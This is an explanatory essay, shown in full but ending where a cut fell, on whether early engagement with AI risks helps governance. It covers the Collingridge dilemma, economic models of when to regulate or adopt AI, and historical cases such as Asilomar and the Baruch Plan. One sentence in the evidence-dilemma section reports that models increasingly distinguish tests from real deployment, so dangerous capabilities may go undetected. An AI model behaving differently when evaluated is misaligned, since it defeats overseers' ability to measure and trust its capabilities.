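# Early engagement by governments and companies with AI risks: does it improve the odds of good governance?

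## What counts as early engagement, and why does timing matter?

AI governance consists of the laws, public institutions, company policies and international agreements that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it addresses severe harms that had not happened when the work began, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or an AI system acting outside anyone's control. Governments met to discuss such dangers at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The European Union (EU) adopted a general law on AI in 2024. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which specify dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each requires.

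Early engagement is attention, spending, commitments or rules that address a risk before its main harms have occurred or been measured. Supporters expect it to improve the odds that AI turns out well. Sceptics reply that people who write rules before they understand a risk may write bad ones that they can't later remove, or ones that favour the leading companies.

### Early relative to what?

People in this debate use "early" in at least three senses. An act can come before the harm. It can come before the technology and its industry are entrenched, which means that so many products, investments and habits depend on them that changing course is very expensive. Or it can come before the capability exists, as when legislators write rules for systems that nobody has yet built.

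An episode from 2025 shows that the same action can be early or late depending on whether it is measured against harm, entrenchment or capability. Several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts). This was early relative to harm, because a test result rather than an attack prompted the safeguards. It was late relative to entrenchment, since at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the same report, and developers had announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies were roughly on time relative to capability, or possibly a little behind, because a developer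 that cannot exclude a capability today may not have been able to exclude it in the previous model either.

A rule written before a capability appears can need revision once it does, as the EU's AI Act did. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, describes the hurried efforts to fit generative AI into the text before its adoption three years later. Acting early was part of the reason the drafters had to revise their proposal.

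### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing matters comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) lays out his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what to change. By the time they know, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

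His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the problems of air pollution or leaded petrol. Chesterman notes in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission studied the dangers of cars in 1906 and ranked the dust they threw up among the chief ones. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and attempts to reduce its emissions meet economic and political resistance.

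Two separate processes produce the dilemma. Knowledge is poor at first because a technology's effects depend on what people later build with it and how they change their behaviour around it. Control weakens later because other technologies come to rely on the technology, and because firms, workers and users acquire a stake in keeping it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article that looks back over some forty years of risk management, makes the main point that these processes need not run at the same speed. It finds the tension real but much less disabling than the starkest version of the dilemma suggests. A new machine may pose a familiar risk because chemists already understand the pollutants it emits. Where knowledge stays poor, as with rare accidents in complex plants, strong control can make up for it, because a small number of competent operators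 can build in several layers of safety without fully understanding what might go wrong.

The hard cases are those in which knowledge and control are both weak. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts AI among them because "artificial intelligence" is one name for many unlike activities, so regulators easily aim at the wrong thing. That assessment predates today's large models and now looks too pessimistic about control. Chesterman's 2026 essay points out that computing power, cloud services and model development are concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions, which gives a government fewer places to watch. But this concentration also gives those firms considerable power to resist control, and it does nothing to improve knowledge.

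### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to advise decision-makers to choose so that they could find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Nor did he conclude that the situation was hopeless or that people should act at once, though the dilemma is often cited in support of both views. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, and they recover some of his practical advice. He recommended keeping several technical options open, monitoring after the decision, and preferring options with low fixed costs where nobody can say what it would cost to fix a mistake. He also advised caution about projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital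 needs and specialised infrastructure, because these are slow and costly to correct. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has most of those features.

Croy raises a good objection to this remedy. Correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of which errors are likely and how bad they would be. Collingridge had denied that anyone could have such an idea. In 1908, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy responds by treating ignorance as a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was also new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car of 1908, and a partial forecast can be enough to justify paying for flexibility. Later writers have also had more confidence in foresight than Collingridge did. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), for example, lists the early study of possible futures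 alongside flexible regulation as a way out of the dilemma.

On this view, the policymakers of 2023 were better placed than the Royal Commission of 1906. Developers can test a model for a dangerous skill before they release it, whereas no one could test a car for its effect on the climate. But a rule about AI is also a decision made under partial ignorance, so Collingridge's advice applies to the rule as well as the technology. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the EU's AI Act already follows this advice, because it acts early and stays flexible through devices such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under official supervision. Their argument rests on the Act's design, which doesn't establish whether correctable rules like these are corrected in practice.

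### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks.

This resembles Collingridge's dilemma but differs in two ways. In his account, the technology becomes harder to change over time. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the intervention can too, so acting early has a drawback even when it is easy. Collingridge also assumed that people would learn about a technology as it was used, which is only partly true of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice, and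 that developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Evidence about one generation of models may also describe systems that developers have since replaced. Legal institutions are slow as well, which scholars call the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as compounding the Collingridge dilemma. A government that waits might therefore learn less than it hoped. How much less, and when waiting is still worthwhile, are questions for formal models of timing.

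### Four kinds of engagement

Much of the disagreement about acting early comes from treating very different actions as if they were the same. It helps to sort them by how hard they are to undo.

Attention, in the form of summits, speeches and commissioned reports, is the easiest kind of engagement to reverse. Within two years of the Bletchley summit, its successor had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes. State capacity is the staff, expertise, access and legal powers that let a government understand AI and act on it, including the public bodies that test models. It comes close to what the political scientist David Guston calls anticipatory governance, which *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes as a society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while it still can. A finance ministry can cut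 a testing body in one budget, though the expertise may take years to rebuild. Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies that no law enforces, so a company can withdraw one with only some damage to its reputation. Binding rules are usually the hardest to remove, because repeal requires a new legal process and by then companies have organised themselves around compliance.

This order is only approximate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, among other things, controlled the export of certain advanced models. The rule was binding, but the next administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it. An executive rule may well disappear in less time than it takes to assemble a competent testing team, though a statute like the EU's is harder to undo.

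Evidence about one of these kinds is weak evidence about the others, because they work through different mechanisms and do different amounts of harm when they fail. If a government laboratory finds a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, that is evidence for state capacity. It doesn't show that the same developer would keep a promise to delay a profitable release, or that a statute would have led to the flaw's discovery. Similarly, a badly drafted statute isn't evidence against hiring people who understand the subject.

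The standard of proof should also depend on the type of rule. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) divide binding rules into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it, such as requirements to register large models or report incidents. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule produces the missing evidence. Requiring the wrong company to register also does little harm, since it only means some unnecessary paperwork.

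Casper and colleagues are arguing against a group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before governments pursue "highly committal policy". The two camps are closer than the tone of the argument suggests, since both want stronger evidence for policies that commit a government to more. They disagree about how much downside process rules have. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, but they assert this more than they show it. They answer the worry that such rules lead to heavier ones by saying that any later step would depend on human decisions about the evidence. That is true, but it will not reassure a company that expects those decisions to go against it.

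### What would count as getting it right

"Good governance" of AI could mean several things, and a measure may do well on one while doing badly on another. The obvious aim is fewer severe harms. Another is to keep the benefits of AI, which a crude rule can lose. For example, Chesterman notes that after the United States limited stem-cell research in 2001, its researchers fell behind those of other countries. Collingridge's work adds a third aim, correcting errors, because it assumes that some early choices will be wrong.

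The remaining criterion is legitimate control, which means that decision-makers hold their authority properly and answer to the people their decisions affect. Chesterman argues that some public decisions draw their legitimacy from how officials reach them as much as from the result. Legitimate control can conflict with preventing harm. When he wrote his 2026 essay, the Trump administration had arranged for the government to scrutinize frontier models before release, through a voluntary scheme with a classified benchmarking process. Such a scheme might prevent a catastrophe and still leave the public unable to judge whether it works. The gap in legitimate control is wider internationally. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and about a hundred were party to none.

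Early engagement improves the odds of these outcomes if they are more likely with it than without it, but we can observe only one of the two cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that a low death toll does not show whether people have managed a rare and catastrophic risk well, since they may have been lucky.

A decade without a disaster is only weak evidence that early engagement works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in a given decade, and that early engagement, if it works, cuts this to 2 per cent. An observer thinks it equally likely that engagement works this well and that it does nothing. If a country that engaged early then goes ten years without a disaster, her confidence that engagement works should rise, by Bayes' rule, from 50 per cent to about 51. A disaster would instead lower it to about 29 per cent, which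 is a substantial drop but far from a refutation. Smaller and more frequent events, such as a flaw that testers caught or a safeguard that failed under attack, are more informative, and the nuclear and aviation industries learned much of what they know from failures of that size.

The comparison also needs to account for what would realistically have happened without early engagement. Some companies might have added safeguards without any government prompting because they feared lawsuits, in which case early engagement deserves less credit than it gets. But governments also rarely do nothing forever. Chesterman's 2026 essay argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each required a world war, though he acknowledges that swift action sometimes happens, citing the agreement to protect the ozone layer. If that pattern holds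 for AI, the usual alternative to early engagement is a response put together after a disaster, by officials who may not have studied the subject beforehand.

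## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

A government that waits for evidence hopes to learn something and then act on it, but it may fail to do either. Since 2023 economists have built several formal models of this choice for AI, and the resulting recommendations differ widely. In one model, society should take decades to adopt AI, while in another it should sometimes adopt AI faster so that any harm shows up sooner. The models are too simple to predict anything, but policymakers can use them to trace each recommendation to the assumption behind it and ask whether that assumption fits AI.

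Several of these papers are about how fast society should adopt AI rather than when it should write rules. The two questions overlap because a rule that restricts a technology usually slows its adoption, but a government can hire experts or require incident reports without slowing adoption much.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The best-known case for going slowly is Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). It models an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology. Each sector can switch to a new one, which makes output grow faster but may have harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" eventually reveals them. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them can't switch back. A planner who cares about total welfare decides when each sector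 should switch.

The planner starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate of λ per year, so the planner grows more optimistic with each quiet year, and μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, μ then falls to about 13 per cent after ten quiet years, 8 per cent after twenty and 3 per cent after forty. A sector should switch to the technology when its immediate gain in output exceeds its expected loss. That loss is μ × λ × η × the long-run cost of being stuck with the technology after a disaster, where η is the probability that the sector cannot go back.

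Sectors in which misuse would do little damage should therefore adopt the new technology before the more dangerous ones. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at one half and let damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

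If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, it should take almost 60. In this model, faster progress calls for slower adoption, at least after an initial period, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay gives up relatively little when growth is rapid and most of the benefits come later. The result requires damages large enough to outweigh what the technology produces after a disaster. With milder damages it can reverse, as shown in the paper's appendix.

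Private firms won't follow this schedule, because they bear only part of the damage. They adopt too soon, and possibly in the wrong order. A social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation even if it were terrible for democracy, so a very harmful use might come early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

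The advice to wait depends on two assumptions. The first is that a sector may be unable to switch back after adopting the new technology. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the expected loss in the formula would vanish, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old. The second is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. The authors make this assumption mostly for simplicity, but they also think it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

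Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner can't learn about the harm without allowing some adoption.

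Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefit b is 1, the damage d is 4, the probability of harm is 35 per cent, and a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. Adopting for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful. With probability 0.65 it is safe and society enjoys the benefit again in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The total is 0.185, so the planner should adopt everywhere at once despite expecting a loss in the first period. With learning, adoption is worthwhile up to a 39 per cent probability of harm, compared with 25 per cent without it.

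In this calculation, society can abandon the technology if it proves harmful. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to do more good than harm should slow down, for the reason Acemoglu and Lensman give. A planner who expects it to do somewhat more harm than good would otherwise keep it out, but may allow a little adoption in order to learn. When adoption is reversible and society learns in the lab, the prospect of learning is no reason to speed up or slow down. The case for delay therefore depends on adoption being irreversible, and it is strongest when society can also learn without using the technology.

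Gans thinks lab results are most reliable when a product behaves the same way outside the lab, as drugs and building materials more or less do, and less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to it. A study of chatbots in schools might find that they make assessment harder and demotivate students, but miss the new ways of learning that appear over several years. Tests before release can show whether an AI model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but they can't measure AI's effect on employment or elections.

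Learning by doing also has the difficulty that reversing the adoption of a technology doesn't undo the harm it has caused. In Gans's model, society can give up the technology but still suffers the damage from the first period. The knowledge gained may justify that damage in the case of misinformation or job losses, but not in the case of a pandemic. Gans says he mainly has in mind harms with recent precedents, and his argument is much stronger for those.

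AI is already in wide use, so it is too late to adopt it slowly from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice can now apply only to uses and capabilities that are not yet widespread.

### A trial release

A society might also learn from use without releasing a system to everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an AI system to a limited group of users in a beta test, and later release it to everyone or withdraw it. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but it also does more harm, because the damage to the rest of the population rises with the number of users. The best size balances what the test may reveal against the harm expected while it runs. In this model, a society that is already fairly sure the harm is small does best to release the system to everyone without a test.

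Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer bears at most as much of the harm as a single household does, whereas society has to count the harm to every household. They also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than everyone else. In their model, a developer left alone therefore skips the test too often, uses too large a group when it does test, and then releases some systems that it ought to withdraw.

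Economists usually answer such problems with a tax equal to the harm done, or with legal liability, which has much the same effect. In the model, this would work perfectly if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay very little, so the threat of a large bill hardly affects its decision. The regulator could charge in advance for expected harm and add a surcharge for optimism, but it can't observe what the developer believes, and the developer would save money by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. A cap on the number of users avoids this problem because it works whatever the developer believes. The best policy is therefore for the regulator to permit full release or require a limited trial, and after a trial to decide whether the system may be released more widely.

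Guerreiro and colleagues determine the "best policy" by measuring welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same scheme will hold back useful systems, at least until the trial changes the regulator's beliefs. A reader who trusts developers' judgement more than officials' therefore has little reason to accept the result. Guerreiro and colleagues don't try to settle whose judgement is right in the paper, a preprint revised in May 2026.

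The paper's treatment of irreversible release is also rather simple. It gives the second period no weight, so the regulator permits systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest, which leaves no role for trials. But a society that can't take a system back from its first users may still be able to keep it from everyone else, as in Gans's irreversible case, so a small trial can still be valuable.

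The paper's real example is Project Glasswing, the AI developer Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. It matches the trial stage of the paper's scheme, but Anthropic chose the restriction itself, whereas in the scheme a regulator decides what happens after the trial.

### What firms know and don't tell

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers and regulators disagree honestly, since neither knows how harmful the system is. In Callander and Li's *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (2024), the firms know exactly how good or bad an innovation would be under each possible policy, but the regulator doesn't. She has to decide whether to approve it after hearing from the firms, which can tell her whatever suits them because she can't check.

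One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. The others want to enter, and only the firm with the best product will profit from the innovation. The entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so they favour approval whenever they would win the new market, whatever the consequences for society. So the regulator learns little from their advice. The incumbent has something to lose, so its support is more credible. But it will support the innovation only if the product is good and the incumbent would win. When a rival would win, the incumbent opposes even a very beneficial innovation.

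Competition therefore makes the regulator's position worse. In the basic version, every firm is equally likely to have the best product, so the incumbent would win the new market half the time against one rival, but only one time in ten against nine. When it would lose, it has no reason to admit that the innovation is good. As the number of firms grows, the innovation's expected benefit rises while the chance of approval falls. For a regulator whose main concern is avoiding harm, that chance falls towards zero.

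Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the American communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and with television, which was then new. The regulator couldn't test these claims and imposed heavy restrictions, which delayed the spread of FM by well over a decade. This is a warning to anyone who wants early rules, because the restrictions were based on fears raised by a company with a stake in the outcome.

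Callander and Li's model applies only where the regulator has no hard information and can't run a small experiment. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could supersede humans, may be such a case. Where a trial would reveal the harm, the regulator can use Guerreiro and colleagues' scheme and needn't rely on lobbyists. But she doesn't always learn what she needs to know from a successful trial. Callander and Li mention the painkiller OxyContin, which passed its clinical trials and still caused an epidemic of addiction.

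Both assumptions about firms are probably partly true for AI. Developers know things about their models that they don't publish, and they are also often surprised by them. A government therefore benefits from being able to examine the systems itself, because it can check what firms tell it and look for harms they haven't found.

### Losing the power to act

In all of these models, the government can still carry out its decision once it has learned enough. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a short chapter with no equations, doubts that it can. He follows Gans in assuming that society learns about AI mostly through use, and therefore learns faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to stop the government from acting on what it has learned. Adoption therefore starts out reversible and becomes less so as the industry grows, whereas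 in Gans's model it is either reversible or not.

He describes a race between how fast the policymaker learns and how fast the industry gains power, which amounts to a political version of the Collingridge dilemma. The answer would be easy only if the technology were old and stable, because the government would then know the right rule and could impose it before an industry formed around the technology.

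According to Callander, how fast a company's wealth turns into political strength depends on how many voters work in the industry and its suppliers, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the company can spend, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system gives their votes more weight. A company with an enormous valuation but few employees might therefore be politically weaker than it looks. As an alarming example, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

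Political power can also lock in the direction of the technology. The first companies in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later companies know this, so they imitate the leaders rather than try an approach that the leaders might persuade the government to exclude. The industry then settles on whatever it happened to try first, which economists call path dependence. This often helps, because people get better at a technology by using it, but Callander sees no such benefit when lobbying causes it.

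Callander gives the strongest economic argument in these papers for acting before the evidence is in. It doesn't follow that early action should take the form of detailed rules. An early technical standard may be exactly what the first companies want, and Callander's own proposals are about which agency should have authority over AI and how to keep market power from turning into political power.

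He also gives no estimate of how fast governments lose their ability to act, and in some circumstances they may gain it. A visible accident or widespread job losses can open a policy window, a short period when a policy change becomes politically possible. A government might then do in a month what it couldn't have done in the previous five years. How well it acts depends partly on what it prepared beforehand.

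### Which early work keeps its value

The economists mostly treat acting early as a single decision about a technology. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord instead asked which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave until later. He was writing about researchers and advocates who want to prevent the destruction of humanity's future, but much of what he says also applies to officials.

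Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood or the best way to deal with it. Someone who spends a decade making a particular kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from another kind, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

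Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens. If a group is heading in the wrong direction, changing course early prevents more wasted effort. Training early in a career brings benefits for longer, as do early improvements to an organisation. Recruiting people and raising money can multiply what is available later, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each depending on the one before, which is a reason to start before the answer is urgent. Ord was least sure about this last point, because business examples suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

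Because it is hard to foresee what form a risk will take, early investment is least likely to be wasted on resources that people can redirect. For a government, this favours hiring technical staff and securing access to AI systems before writing detailed requirements for a particular design. If the danger takes an unexpected form, the staff can still work on it, but the requirements may be useless. Ord thought specific research was also worth doing early if it shows whether a risk is real, or gives a new field enough credibility to attract others. Early tests of AI models could do both.

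The tenth and the hundredfold are guesses, as Ord more or less says, and the balance between early and late work depends on how much time is left. In 2014 he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years to build up resources before most of the risk arrived. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he puts his median for AI capable of transforming the world at 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. The case for postponing specific work is clearly weaker than it was in 2014.

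In the later essay, Ord also argues that policymakers can't wait for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until the events are upon them, when only hurried responses will be possible, so waiting for certainty means choosing "one of the bluntest and least effective options available". He recommends that governments prepare somewhat more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. But he also wants people to keep doing work that takes years to produce results. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

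### An invented example

A simple example with invented numbers can show how these considerations trade off. The example has two periods, and the government learns between them whether the technology is harmful. The probability that it is harmful is 0.3, in which case it causes a loss of 100 in the second period unless a rule is in force. A rule costs 10 in compliance and lost benefits for each period it applies.

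Never acting has an expected cost of 30. A permanent rule adopted now costs 20, whether or not anyone needs it. Adopting a rule now and repealing it if it proves unnecessary costs 10 in the first period and, with probability 0.3, another 10 in the second, for an expected cost of 13. If repeal succeeds only with probability r, the expected cost is 20 − 7r, because an unnecessary rule sometimes stays in force.

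A government that waits loses nothing in the first period. If the technology turns out to be harmful, which has a probability of 0.3, there is a probability q that the government can still impose a rule and lose only 10. If it can't, it loses the full 100. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (10q + 100(1 − q)), or 30 − 27q. Callander essentially argues that q will be low and falling.

Waiting is better than the permanent rule if q is above 0.37, and better than the repealable rule if q is above 0.63. So at q = 0.5 the government should prefer the repealable rule (13) to waiting (16.5), and waiting to the permanent rule (20). That ranking assumes that repeal always works. If repeal succeeds less than half the time, waiting is better than the repealable rule too.

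The government could also spend 2 in the first period on state capacity, making it more likely to be able to act when the evidence arrives. If this raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, the cost of waiting, including the spending, falls from 16.5 to 7.7, the lowest of any option. The size of that advantage depends on a generous assumption about how much the spending raises q. If q rose only to 0.7, the total would be 13.1, about the same as for the repealable rule. Even so, an increase of just 0.08 would be enough for the spending to pay for itself compared with waiting unprepared.

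The calculation so far assumes that every early rule works. Ord's point about nearsightedness is a reason to doubt that, since a government that writes a rule before it understands the harm may aim at the wrong thing. If an early rule misses its target with probability 0.2, and the government can't correct it in time, the expected extra loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. This loss is the same for the permanent rule and the repealable one, because repealing a rule that fails to protect anyone doesn't prevent the harm.

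| Policy | Expected cost if an early rule always works | Expected cost if it misses one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| No rule in either period | 30 | 30 |
| Permanent rule now | 20 | 26 |
| Rule now, with certain repeal if unneeded | 13 | 19 |
| Wait, with q = 0.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Spend 2 on capacity and wait, with q = 0.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

A one-in-five chance of missing makes the repealable rule worse than waiting at q = 0.5, because it lowers the value of q above which waiting is better from 0.63 to 0.41. A government that is very unlikely to be able to act later would still do better to adopt the flawed rule, since waiting leads to a loss of 24.6 at q = 0.2.

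The example leaves out a lot. It favours waiting by assuming that no harm occurs in the first period and that a late rule always works. It also assumes that the government learns the truth without effort, whatever it does. If Gans is right that people learn through use, a rule that restricts use may prevent the government from finding out that the rule is unnecessary. A requirement to report incidents could have the opposite effect and raise q, so an early rule that imposes little burden may itself be a form of capacity.

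The example treats a 30 per cent chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a certain loss of 30. If the loss were a catastrophe, most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the gamble, which strengthens the case for any policy that makes the large loss less likely. The example also has one government and no companies, so it leaves out companies that lobby, move abroad or hide what they know. It also assumes that q and r are fixed and independent. A legislature too divided to pass a rule in an emergency may also be too divided to repeal a bad one, and then both waiting and the repealable rule would be worse than the example suggests.

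## What happened when earlier technologies were governed early?

Whether an early rule is worthwhile depends largely on how likely a government is to be able to act later and how likely it is to repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. Nobody can measure either likelihood for AI. People acted on several earlier technologies before the harm occurred, or before they knew whether there would be any, and historians can now see what they got right and whether they changed course. Writers mostly picked these cases because they were famous, so the cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

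### Recombinant DNA

The standard example of success is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined how successful the meeting had been and whether it held lessons for people preparing for AI. She did the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI.

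In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result back into the bacterium but called it off after another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Worried colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to pause certain experiments. Everyone complied, including people who disagreed with the request.

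The conference ended the pause. It recommended matching four levels of precaution to risk and postponing one class of experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety came in, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research.

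The scientists at Asilomar acted before any harm had occurred, but they could already do the experiments that worried them. Grace looked for signs that they were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away and found almost none. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they were fully occupied with what was already possible. Asilomar is therefore reasonable evidence that scientists will act on a speculative danger if it is also immediate, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they will act on distant ones.

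The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody found out whether the precautions would have worked. There is some reason to doubt it, because one safeguard was a weakened strain of bacteria that supposedly couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and it proved hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also gives a hypothetical example in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. The procedures would solve half the problem if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if one escape would devastate civilisation.

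The precautions made laboratories safer in general, at a time when people with no training in handling microbes were entering the field. But the pause delayed promising research, and Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more effective.

Asilomar did less well on legitimate control. Many participants wanted to forestall outside regulation, and on the last night a law professor's talk about liability scared them into producing recommendations the next day. The organisers kept genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons off the agenda, and went on editing the statement after the conference had voted for it. Critics complained that the people making the decision stood to gain if the research continued. Berg himself noticed that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe.

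The conference also fostered a way of thinking that outlasted the strict rules. Marken notes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that much of the mindset from the 1975 meeting equated physical containment with safety. Equating the two is little help with engineered crops, which people intend to release.

### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard is a better example of early action on a distant danger. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first bomb, and foresaw its use in explosives. By 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret, according to the research group AI Impacts.

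Grace studied Szilard too, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, with a warning that no one had independently vetted them. She found that his predictions were good but his actions achieved much less. It isn't clear whether he meant his patent to hide the technology or to interest the military, and it did neither. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

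Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. The warning prompted the government to set up a committee on uranium, but Grace doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration. If the letter did have a large effect, it hastened the development of the atomic bomb, which Szilard feared Germany might build first.

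The next attempt came after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations that would have put the dangerous parts of nuclear energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once a system of control was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

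The Baruch Plan came after the bomb had done harm but before nuclear weapons were entrenched, when only one country had them and it had very few. The plan failed because each side would have had to give up something it might never get back, relying on a promise from a rival it didn't trust. Better forecasting would not have solved that problem, since everyone involved already knew what the bomb could do.

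### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended letting scientists study human embryos in the laboratory under licence, but for no more than 14 days after fertilisation.

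The committee chose that number partly because the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's main axis, appears at about that point. After that, the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was also a compromise between people who objected to any research on embryos and people who saw great medical value in it. Some members dissented because they wanted no such research at all. A limit counted in days also gave inspectors something definite to check.

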